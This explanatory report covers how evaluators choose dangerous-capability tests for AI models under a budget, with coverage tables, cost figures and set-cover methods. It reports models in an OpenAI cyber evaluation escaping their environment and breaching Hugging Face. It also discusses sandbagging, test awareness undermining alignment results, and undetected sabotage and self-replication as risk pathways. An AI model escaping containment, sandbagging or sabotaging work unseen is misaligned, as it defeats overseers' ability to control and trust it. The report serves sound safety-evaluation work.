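# Choosing dangerous-capability evaluations under a compute or time budget

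## What these evaluations are and why some must be left out

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, whether or not it tends to do so. These harms include biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI research that runs with little human involvement. Developers run these tests on new models, usually before release, and government institutes and independent organisations run some of their own. Few evaluators, if any, can run every available test at full depth on every model. The quickest tests finish within days on a computer, but the slowest need laboratories, specialists and volunteers. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to shorten some tests, postpone others and leave a few out.

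### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which look for a propensity to do harm, such as by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. The paper defines extreme harm as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. It lists nine capabilities worth testing, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning and the ability to tell a test from real use.

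A model can have the ability to cause harm without the propensity to do so. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, gives the example of an obedient model that helps a malicious user with a harmful task. That model is dangerous even though nothing is wrong with its alignment in the narrow sense. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a cautious rule for such cases, which is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned.

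The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of evaluation in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. "Maximal capability" evaluations look for the most a model can do before guardrails are added, while safeguard evaluations measure what users can still get it to do afterwards. The difference matters when interpreting a low score, because a model that declines to answer a question about pathogens shows that its refusal training works on that question, not what it knows. Some developers therefore keep versions with reduced refusals purely for testing.

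### Five forms of test

Question sets are the simplest form. The evaluator gives the model a fixed list of questions, and a program marks the answers. In a harmless example, the model might read a table from a published biology paper and choose which of four conclusions the table supports. Question sets are easy to repeat, and their results are easy to compare across models, but they test knowledge and reasoning on paper, not the ability to complete an attack.

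In an automated agent task, the model gets a computer, some tools and a goal, and works through many steps without help. One example from METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomy, is finding duplicate transactions in payment data while accounting for historical exchange rates and awkward time zones. A skilled person would need between 16 and 64 hours to do this. The task is harmless, but a model that can complete it alone has much of the ability that a long harmful project would require.

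Simulated networks extend the agent task to cyberattacks. The evaluator builds a closed network of virtual machines, plants a text file on one of them, and gives the model an ordinary user account on another. The model succeeds if it reads the file. The evaluator must also budget for containment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, an episode that CSIS recounts at length.

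In expert red-teaming, a specialist probes the model freely. A microbiologist might spend a day asking it to diagnose a failed culture of baker's yeast, and note where its advice would have saved a beginner a week. The method finds things that no fixed test was designed to find, but it is poor at measuring how much they matter. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) explains that exercises typically end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports rarely include a baseline of what the same people could have done with a search engine.

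An uplift trial supplies that baseline by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model's help. For example, two groups of novices might attempt a routine laboratory procedure on a harmless microbe, one with the model and the web, the other with the web alone. Two results that CSIS reports side by side show that the measured effect can depend heavily on the task. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. (If one in five of the comparison group had succeeded, this would mean that a little over half of those with the model did.) A trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work. Writing a protocol and carrying it out are different capabilities, so an evaluator who tests only the writing has not measured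 whether the model helps with the laboratory work.

### Elicitation and thresholds

A model's score depends on how much effort the evaluator puts into elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or more attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, where OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws. A later project gave the same model better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites experiments on agent tasks in which changing the elicitation affected the results far more than changing the model version.

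METR judges whether elicitation is sufficient by asking whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. The other common approach is to match elicitation effort to the resources of the adversaries of concern. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that if those adversaries are well funded, evaluations run on trivial budgets may systematically underestimate what they could do with the model. Developers more readily accept this principle than specify how they apply it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to scale elicitation to the resources of the relevant actors, and observes that the company could say more about what it assumes those resources are and how much compute it uses for fine-tuning.

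Developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of capability at which they require stronger safeguards. One typical threshold, used as an example in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No test measures this ability directly, so evaluators test parts of it, or safe stand-ins for it, and then judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

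### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

A success shows that the model can do at least what it did, such as read the planted file. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the elicitation was weak, the task was a poor proxy for the real thing, or the sample was too small to show an effect. The model could also have been sandbagging, that is, performing below its ability on the evaluation.

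Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, build this asymmetry into a formal model. They place every test on a scale of danger *y* and write *M*(*y*) = 1 when the tests detect the system achieving level *y*. The estimate of how dangerous the system is, *ŷ*, is then the highest level so detected:

*ŷ* = sup { *y* : *M*(*y*) = 1 }

Under their assumptions, *ŷ* is a lower bound on the true level. It tends to be too low when the suite lacks tests near the top of the model's range.

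Barnett and Thiergart argue from the same asymmetry that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been optimal. In practice, evaluators routinely rely on failures. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, argue that a model that convincingly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and that such a failure may be enough to rule out elevated risk.

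Much of the disagreement depends on which risk is being evaluated. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluators need only find whatever an attacker could find. They doubt that current evaluations meet this demanding standard, but more effort and better access bring evaluators closer to it. A failure on an easy task after serious elicitation is then considerable evidence that the model lacks the capability. The evidence is much weaker if the model can recognise a test and has reason to do badly on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much verbalised awareness of testing in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it did not regard its own results as reliable evidence of alignment. Those tests measured behaviour, not capability, but a model that can recognise one kind of test can presumably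 recognise the other.

A limited budget makes this problem worse. Cutting elicitation is one of the easiest ways to save money, but if a model then fails an evaluation, the failure is weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

### Who chooses, and what they run short of

Developers have the deepest access to their models and know the most about how they were made, but they are short of specialists and time before launch. A company that trains many models must also decide which ones warrant serious testing. Even developers can't run some kinds of evaluation routinely. The Frontier Model Forum calls uplift studies "extremely resource intensive" and suggests running them periodically to gauge the general state of risk, instead of on each release.

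Government institutes and independent evaluators depend on the developer for the model itself. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides that dependence into access, information and time. Outsiders can often only send prompts and read outputs, and cannot inspect the model's internals or fine-tune it. They often know little about its training data or the developer's own results. They also have very little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less for Sonnet 4.5.

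According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build scaffolding to suit the model or re-run tests that broke. More money does not give them more time, so a well-funded institute with five days may have to choose from the tests it already has ready, much as a poorly funded one would. But a longer window means that the developer must supervise the evaluators for longer and may have to delay a release. The model may also change in the meantime, so that the evaluators end up having tested a version that nobody will use.

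Regulators also choose evaluations, though indirectly, through what they require of model providers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. Mougan and colleagues explain that EU law also requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate, meaning suited to their aim, no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not clearly out of balance with their benefit. A regulator that asks for an evaluation must therefore be able to explain why it chose that one.

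### An affordable programme from 2024

METR's example protocol of March 2024 is an early and unusually concrete description of a manageable evaluation programme, though it is no longer current. METR designed it for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. The protocol groups tasks into levels by how long a skilled person would need, from about a minute to 256 hours, with each level covering times four times as long as the level below. The team averages the model's success rate within each level, adds the averages to get *L*, and converts *L* to a time horizon of 4^*L* / 60 hours. A model with success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels, and zero above, has an *L* of about 3.3 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. METR said that a horizon below one hour made a substantial risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 0.1%, unlikely.

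The protocol also covers cases where the safety argument requires 95% confidence that the model is below a threshold, but the confidence interval still includes that threshold. The team must then either run all the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. If it has no budget left to rerun the tasks, it must treat the model as above the threshold.

All of this covered one risk category, autonomous systems that carry out harmful projects end to end. METR wanted separate evaluations for risks it said the protocol would miss, such as advice that helps someone engineer a pandemic and narrow scientific skill that leads to new weapons. The target of a few million dollars and a month was therefore for a single category, and METR still called its evaluations relatively expensive and hoped for cheaper approximations.

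### The problem

Suppose an evaluator has a collection of evaluations, each of which takes some money, compute, staff time and calendar time, and a list of risk pathways, each a specific route from a capability to harm within some risk category. Some pathways matter more than others, and some evaluations bear on several pathways. The evaluator must choose which evaluations to run, how deeply and in what order, without exceeding the budget. The evaluator must also know which serious risks remain untested, because a tight budget will leave some pathways untested whatever the choice.

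A neighbouring problem looks almost the same on paper. Within a single benchmark, an evaluator may want to run only some of the tasks. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), on AI agents that test software for security holes, selects a subset *S* whose results agree as closely as possible with the full benchmark's, subject to the condition that the costs *c* of the chosen tasks stay within a budget *B*:

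Σ_{*t* ∈ *S*} *c_t* ≤ *B*

The same inequality applies when choosing among whole evaluations, but the objective does not, because there is no overall score for the subset to reproduce. Forty well-chosen security tasks may stand in for a hundred, since the other sixty measure much the same thing, but even the full set cannot replace a missing laboratory trial. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), which presents a method for deciding how many trials each scenario within an evaluation should get, warns that a scenario given few trials because it had shown no sign of failure should be treated as unexamined, not as verified safe. This warning applies even more strongly when choosing among whole evaluations.

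Little published work addresses how to choose among whole evaluations. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the European AI Office, report that regulators have no clear, scientifically grounded method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate. In early 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy invited research on the open question of when results from evaluations that take few resources should trigger ones that take many. Bova and colleagues model how to allocate testing effort, but they measure all danger on one scale, so their model doesn't address whether to give up a biology test or a cyber test. The usable methods therefore come from long-standing optimisation research on choosing sets under a budget, research on compressing benchmarks, and the working habits of professional testers.

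## Tabulating the risks, the evaluations and their costs

An evaluator who wants to compare possible selections needs the risks, the tests and the prices in one place. A coverage table provides this. Each row is a risk pathway with a weight for its importance, and each column is an evaluation with its cost. A mark in a cell means that the evaluation tests that pathway. The coverage of any selection *S* is then a simple ratio, where *w_i* is the weight of pathway *i*:

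coverage(*S*) = (sum of *w_i* over the pathways that at least one evaluation in *S* tests) / (sum of all *w_i*)

A pathway counts once, however many of the selected evaluations test it. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to decide how to define the rows and when to mark a cell. An evaluator who is careless about either can get almost any coverage figure from the same set of tests.

### Starting from published lists

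The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is a sensible first source. It names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

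According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess these four risks and also look for others. An appendix to the Code lists fourteen model capabilities that could contribute to systemic risks. Some, such as processing images or using software tools, are harmless in themselves, so an evaluator cannot simply use all fourteen as table rows.

OpenAI has a shorter list. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's capability thresholds, tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework also lists areas that could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, through measures such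 as restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so anyone copying its categories should check for a newer version. Evaluators can go through Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's published frameworks in the same way.

The lists differ on manipulation, which is one of the EU's four risks but not one of OpenAI's three. It is safer to start with every risk that appears on any of the lists, because removing a row later leaves a record of the decision, while nobody will notice a risk that was never in the table.

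Such frameworks may also give little help with the columns. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI's framework contains almost nothing about which evaluations the company runs. OpenAI gives that information in its system cards, the reports it publishes alongside its models.

### From categories to pathways

"Cyber offence" is too broad to be a useful row in the table. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) describe how to narrow such a category, drawing on their work at Pattern Labs, which builds security evaluations. They start with the decision the results will inform, then work out who might cause harm and how, describe specific scenarios, identify the capabilities that would make a critical difference in them, and set a threshold for each capability.

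Their running example is an official who must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The official worries that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure, and is concerned only with insiders, meaning developers who already work at the target power stations or waterworks. General programming skill is not a critical capability here, because the insiders already have it. Researching the target from outside also matters little, because they work there. But the insiders lack the ability to move from one machine to others inside the network while still running malicious code. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the threshold for this capability is met when the system writes code that spreads through the network and does damage 10% of the time against the security products the infrastructure actually uses.

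The official would need different rows for a different attacker. A criminal gang abroad would have to research the target and break in, so both capabilities would return to the table. Gekker and colleagues recommend concentrating on capabilities that are bottlenecks for attackers, that cover the hardest part of the work, or that let attackers operate on a much larger scale. This keeps the table short, because an attack may have twenty steps but only two or three that the would-be attackers can't already do.

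A developer's threshold can also show where to split a category. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in OpenAI's framework. It can independently discover unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or it can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. These should be separate rows, since a model might be excellent at finding flaws in source code but fail to carry out an attack on a live network. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* bases this conclusion on the model's ability to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. A single row for cyber would not show which of the two abilities the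 evaluator had tested.

### How fine to make the rows

Suppose an evaluator has one row called "cyber" and a 200-question computer security quiz that takes little compute or time to run. The quiz is about cyber, so the evaluator marks the cell, and coverage of cyber is 100%.

Now suppose the evaluator splits the row into five. One is knowledge of security, and the other four come from the EU Code's description of cyber offence: automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling. The quiz tests only the first. If the five rows have equal weights, coverage falls to 20%, although the model and the quiz have not changed. The split also affects the choice of evaluations. A simulated network adds no coverage to the one-row table, because the quiz has already filled the row, but after the split it may be the only way to fill some of the other four rows.

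Splitting a risk into two rows makes no difference when both rows have marks in exactly the same columns, because the evaluator can merge them and add their weights without changing the coverage of any selection. Splitting matters when an evaluation tests one part of the risk but not the other, including when no evaluation tests the other part. Untested parts are easy to miss, because evaluators who base their rows on the tests they already have will produce a table with no gaps, even when real gaps exist.

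Rows can also be too narrow. Gekker and colleagues note that vulnerability research could count as one capability or as a separate capability for each type of flaw, and that a suite containing every meaningfully different vulnerability is essentially impractical. A table with a row for each would be nearly empty, and nobody could justify the weights. It is reasonable to stop splitting rows when knowing the answer for one row but not its neighbour would no longer affect what the developer does with the model.

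### What public benchmarks leave blank

Evaluators may be able to fill some of the cells with scores that developers already publish, without running new tests. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, investigated how much of the EU's list such scores would cover. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which appeared in developers' own reports, and used a language model to label which of the Code's capabilities and behavioural tendencies each question tests. To check the labels, they had experts label 597 questions by hand. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

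They then grouped the labels under the Code's four systemic risks. The second column below gives their figure for each risk, and the third gives the number of questions about that risk's central capability.

| Systemic risk | Coverage reported | Questions on the central capability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
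| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research |

The figure for manipulation shows the trouble with broad rows. It is high because Prandi and colleagues counted questions about hallucination (stating false things as fact) and discriminatory bias as bearing on manipulation, and these two labels account for about 94% of the total. Getting facts wrong in an exam does not show that a model can persuade people, and only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the collection, concern persuasion or deception. A question can have several labels, so adding the labels together may count some questions more than once.

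Other questions were also labelled loosely. The best-covered capability was processing multiple modalities, such as images and sound, with 9,502 questions. Prandi and colleagues point out that most of these are written entirely in text and only refer to something visual, as when a geometry question describes a diagram.

The zeros are more convincing, because generous labelling would tend to hide gaps, not create them. But they apply only to six benchmarks, most of which test general knowledge and reasoning. Prandi and colleagues' survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used a biosecurity benchmark called SecureBio, which was not among the six, and the study left out the confidential tests that outside evaluators run. The study therefore shows that an evaluator can't fill the most heavily weighted rows with the general benchmark scores that developers advertise, but not that nobody tests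 for self-replication.

### Setting the weights

A pathway's weight represents how bad it would be to leave that pathway untested. Criteria for setting weights can come from the Code, which lists features that make a systemic risk more serious: the harm happens faster than anyone can respond, it sets off other harms, it is very hard to reverse, or a few people can cause a disproportionate amount of it. An engineered pandemic has all four.

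Because coverage adds weights together, the weights have a precise meaning that evaluators can check. If laboratory uplift has a weight of 5, biology knowledge 3 and manipulation 2, the evaluator is claiming that leaving laboratory uplift untested is exactly as bad as leaving out both of the others. An evaluator who finds this absurd should change the weights. Comparisons like this are more useful than asking experts to rate importance out of ten, because they resemble the choices that a tight budget will force.

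An evaluator who splits a row must also divide its weight among the new rows. If "cyber" has a weight of 8 and each of its five parts also gets 8, cyber's total weight rises to 40, five times what the evaluator intended.

The weight given to each row can differ between models. Mougan and colleagues suggest that, where no earlier risk estimate exists, evaluators could choose evaluations using early indicators such as the training data, the scale of deployment and whether the model will be openly available. For example, an evaluator might reasonably give the biology rows more weight for a model trained on many virology papers.

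Legal duties should be kept separate from the weights. A developer that follows the EU's code must assess manipulation even if its own experts would give that risk a weight of 2. Raising the weight until manipulation is always selected would distort every other comparison in the table. It is cleaner to keep the weight and require every selection to include a manipulation test.

### What earns a mark

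The evaluator must next decide which pathways each test actually measures. An article in *Science* by Mougan and colleagues, which grew out of workshops held by the European AI Office, gives four criteria for an evaluation suitable for assessing a risk. Gekker and colleagues describe cases that show how tests can fail to meet these criteria.

A *realistic* evaluation reflects the conditions a real attacker or user would face, such as noisy inputs and incomplete information. Some safety evaluations run without internet access, for good reasons, but most real attackers have it.

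A *sensitive* evaluation can detect meaningful changes in performance. If every recent model passes a test, or none comes close, the next result will add very little. Marks can therefore become outdated. If every new model now passes a vulnerability test that was informative two years ago, the evaluator should remove the test's mark or define the pathway at a higher level of difficulty.

An evaluation is *specific* if it relates closely enough to the risk. Evaluators have used challenges from CSAW, a hacking competition, to measure cyber capability. One challenge is to find a path through a maze hidden inside a machine-learning model, which a standard search algorithm can do. Solving it shows some skill in computer science but not a worrying cyber capability.

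A *rigorous* evaluation follows the principles of measurement science, including validity and reliability. In one test of hacking skill, a model wrote a command and its correct output, including the hidden answer, without running anything. The challenge was evidently in its training data, so its success showed that it could remember the answer.

Evaluations meet these criteria to different degrees, and Mougan and colleagues leave the minimum to be decided case by case, so a yes-or-no mark is a simplification. Evaluators could instead enter a fraction, such as 0.6 for a test that examines a pathway fairly well, but they would have to justify that number. Either mark applies to an evaluation at a stated depth, with a given number of attempts and amount of elicitation.

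### Removing dominated evaluations

After suitability, Mougan and colleagues consider necessity. They call an evaluation necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. Burden includes money, time, staff and intrusiveness, such as needing access to sensitive parts of the model. In the coverage table, the evaluator can delete a dominated evaluation, meaning one for which another column has marks in all the same rows, is at least as informative in each and is less burdensome.

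Mougan and colleagues represent each evaluation method as a curve on a graph of effectiveness against burden. Each point on the curve is a version of the method, run with more or fewer samples or with better or worse scaffolding. The necessary evaluations lie on the Pareto frontier of all the curves combined, where an evaluator can't gain effectiveness without accepting more burden.

It is often hard to say that two evaluations are equally effective, because one may be more realistic and the other more reliable. Mougan and colleagues concede that no single measure settles the matter, and that where the evidence is incomplete, someone must make a normative judgement about whether the remaining differences matter. Evaluators should therefore delete a column on these grounds only when the case is clear.

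The last step, balancing, is to decide whether the information from an evaluation is worth its burden. This depends on how dangerous the model seems, how confident the evaluator is in that estimate, how large the provider is, and how far its constraints are self-inflicted. On this view, a developer that gives itself four days for testing before a launch date it chose cannot rely very heavily on the shortage of time as a justification.

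### Three cyber evaluations compared

Mougan and colleagues apply their scheme to one pathway, in which a malicious actor uses a model to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in an open-source codebase. They compare three existing evaluation methods, all of which run the model repeatedly on such tasks in a controlled environment.

| | HonestCyberEval | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
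| Task | The model receives the specific code segments that contain planted flaws | Conditions closer to those in which security experts work, with tasks from across the attack process | A larger and more varied set of vulnerabilities, from discovery to exploitation |
| Burden | Simple to set up and cheap to run | Several systems to set up and coordinate, and more computing | Apparently the most expensive of the three |
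| What the result is worth | Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of risk | Shows gradual progress and where the model fails | The strongest statistical support |

Mougan and colleagues conclude that none of the three tests is redundant, because each can reach some level of effectiveness with fewer resources than the other two. HonestCyberEval gives the model so much help that an evaluator learns little from a success and then needs to run one of the harder tests. They therefore suggest that a regulator might require the tests in stages.

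The comparison is qualitative, with no prices or model scores, so readers cannot check where the three methods lie on the frontier. The closest it comes to a figure is the judgement that CyberGym "appears" to be the most expensive. The pathway is also narrow. Mougan and colleagues note that the three methods leave out other kinds of attack, such as breaking encryption, so an evaluator who ran all three would still have covered only part of the cyber category.

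### What evaluations cost to run

Most published cost figures are for automated tests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects many of them. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents on standard tasks, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The average was less than $2 per run, or about $490 for each model on each benchmark.

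Costs varied widely around these averages. Testing one agent on one full benchmark cost between 12 cents and $2,829, depending on the benchmark, the model and the set-up. Part of the difference comes from model prices, since Claude Opus 4.1 costs 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash for each word it reads. The agent set-up, meaning the software around the model and the amount of text it may produce, also affects the cost. One project spent $22,000 comparing set-ups and found that the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks.

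More expensive agents do not reliably score better. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one agent cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, while another, with a different model and different software, cost $171 and succeeded 42% of the time. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities want to measure the model's best performance, so they may have to try several set-ups rather than assume that the most expensive is the strongest. The table should include the cost of these trials.

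Repeating runs to reduce noise multiplies everything. With eight repetitions, the leaderboard's $40,000 would become about $320,000.

Tests in which an agent trains models or reproduces research are especially expensive, and they matter here because they bear on the automation of AI research. Hugging Face gives these approximate costs for testing one agent once:

| Evaluation | Task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
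| RE-Bench | Seven research-engineering problems, up to 8 hours each | $140–$840 |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | Write the code for 20 research papers, without running it | $4,200 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicate the same 20 papers in full | $9,500 |

The figures for MLE-Bench and PaperBench are based on OpenAI's o1 models, which date from 2024, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. The RE-Bench figure covers only computing hardware. OpenAI created the Code-Dev version of PaperBench because many groups could not afford the original. It costs less than half as much, but it doesn't show whether the agent's code works. An evaluator should give a cut-down version like this its own column and reconsider each of its marks.

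Staff are a further cost. Under the Code, evaluation teams should have suitable expertise, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field, and enough engineering support to catch software bugs and refusals that would artificially lower a model's score.

### Trials with people

For an uplift trial, the bill for the model is a minor item. The main expense is participants, and statistics determines how many the trial needs. If a fraction *p*₁ of people succeed without the model and *p*₂ succeed with it, then the number required in each group is approximately

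*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The constant 7.84 reflects the conventional choice of a 5% chance of seeing an effect when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the model doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%, the trial needs 79 people in each group, or 158 in all, which is close to the 153 participants in the laboratory trial that CSIS reported. If the task is harder and the model doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%, the trial needs 432 people in each group. A trial with 150 people would probably miss that effect.

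If each of the 158 participants spends two weeks in a laboratory with room for 20 at a time, the trial takes eight rounds, or 16 weeks, and uses 1,580 working days of participants' time. Recruitment, ethical approval, supervision and analysis add to this. Few developers will hold back a release for that long, so an uplift trial is more likely to test an earlier model. The evaluator must then judge how far the result applies to the new one.

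### Building costs and running costs

Mougan and colleagues separate the cost of developing an evaluation from that of running it. Development includes designing the tasks and fitting them into the provider's systems, and for some tests it costs more than running them. METR had human experts make 71 attempts at the RE-Bench problems to set a baseline, and PaperBench relies on a marking scheme with 8,316 criteria. Gekker and colleagues add the cost of upkeep, since test environments need maintenance and rapid progress soon makes many benchmarks too easy. If the answers leak into training data, the evaluator may have to write new tasks.

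Suppose that an evaluation costs *F* to build and *v* to run once, and that the evaluator uses it on *n* models before it becomes obsolete. The average cost per model is

*c* = *F*/*n* + *v*

If a simulated network costs $300,000 to build and $5,000 to run for each model, the total cost per model is $305,000 if the evaluator tests only one model and $35,000 if it tests ten.

When choosing tests for this month's model, the evaluator should enter in the table only the running cost of any test that already exists, because the money spent building it can't be recovered. For a test that doesn't exist yet, the evaluator must add the cost of building it. This makes new tests look expensive next to existing ones every month, so a pathway that has no test may never get one. Evaluators can avoid this by deciding separately which tests to build, with a budget that covers several models.

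Some evaluations also share resources. Two cyber evaluations that use the same closed network, for example, take less of the budget together than the sum of their entries in the table. An evaluator with many such pairs should list the shared part separately.

### An example with eight evaluations

The figures in the following table are invented, but their proportions are meant to be plausible. The table has eight pathways, with a total weight of 30, and eight evaluations, labelled A to H. The evaluations already exist, so the costs are only for running them, in arbitrary units that combine money, computing and staff time.

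| Risk pathway | Weight | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | 3 | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | | |
| Novice laboratory uplift | 5 | | ✓ | | | | | | |
| Vulnerability discovery | 3 | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| End-to-end network attack | 5 | | | | ✓ | | | | |
| AI research automation | 4 | | | | | ✓ | | | |
| Autonomous replication | 4 | | | | | | ✓ | | |
| Manipulation | 2 | | | | | | | ✓ | |
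| Undetected sabotage | 4 | | | | | | | | ✓ |
| **Cost** | | **2** | **80** | **10** | **40** | **30** | **20** | **15** | **20** |

Evaluation A is a set of biology questions, and B is an uplift trial of novices doing laboratory work. C is a set of vulnerability-finding tasks, and D is a simulated network that the model must break into and cross. E is a set of AI research tasks. F tests whether the model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. G is a trial of how far the model can change people's beliefs or behaviour, and H tests whether the model could damage work entrusted to it without its overseers noticing. Running all eight costs 217, and the uplift trial accounts for more than a third of that.

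Two of the marks rest on assumptions. D has a mark for vulnerability discovery because, in this example, the model must find an unpublished flaw to cross the network. If known flaws were enough, D would test only the network attack. B has a mark for biology knowledge because the novices rely on the model for explanations throughout, and the organisers keep and assess its answers.

C and D together have a coverage of 8/30, or about 27%, because vulnerability discovery counts only once. Counting it twice would give 11/30. Under this formula, testing a pathway in a second way does not increase coverage. Gekker and colleagues nevertheless recommend some overlap, because a capable model can fail one test for reasons unrelated to its ability.

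None of the eight evaluations is dominated. B tests everything A does but needs 40 times the budget, and D tests everything C does but needs four times the budget. Each of the other four is the only test of its pathway. An evaluator with a budget below 217 must therefore give something up, whichever evaluation they drop.

Even at 217, the table covers only the risks its author thought to include. It has no row for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, which are all on the EU's list, so 100% coverage would still leave them untested. The costs also leave out calendar time. The biology questions might take an afternoon and the uplift trial four months, so an evaluator with plenty of money but only three weeks could not run B.

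## Selecting a set with set cover, greedy and exact methods

Once the coverage table is complete, choosing evaluations becomes a standard optimisation problem with two versions. In *weighted set cover*, the evaluator looks for the selection that tests every pathway on the smallest budget, which is useful for working out how much to request. In *budgeted maximum coverage*, the budget is fixed, and the evaluator looks for the selection within it that tests pathways with the greatest total weight. This version is useful for deciding how to use the budget once it has been granted.

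Both problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Much of the research is therefore about shortcuts and how far their results can fall below the best possible. The most important shortcut is greedy selection, in which the evaluator repeatedly adds whichever evaluation looks like the best value next. A table with eight columns is small enough to solve exactly, but many people who choose tests by hand already do something like greedy selection, so it helps to know when it goes wrong.

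### Covering every pathway at the lowest cost

The University of Washington's *CSE421*, a course on algorithms, describes the greedy method for weighted set cover. At each step, the evaluator divides the compute or time each remaining evaluation requires by the number of uncovered pathways it would cover, and adds the evaluation with the lowest result. The process ends when every pathway is covered. The pathways' weights don't affect the selection, because every pathway must be covered.

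In the example, the evaluator first picks the biology questions (A), at a cost of 2 for one pathway, and then the vulnerability tasks (C) at 10. The simulated network (D) costs 40 and tests two pathways, so at the start it would have cost 20 per pathway. But C has already covered vulnerability discovery, so D now costs 40 for the one pathway it would add. The evaluator therefore adds G, F, H and E before D, and adds the uplift trial (B) last, at 80 for one new pathway. This selection contains all eight evaluations and costs 217.

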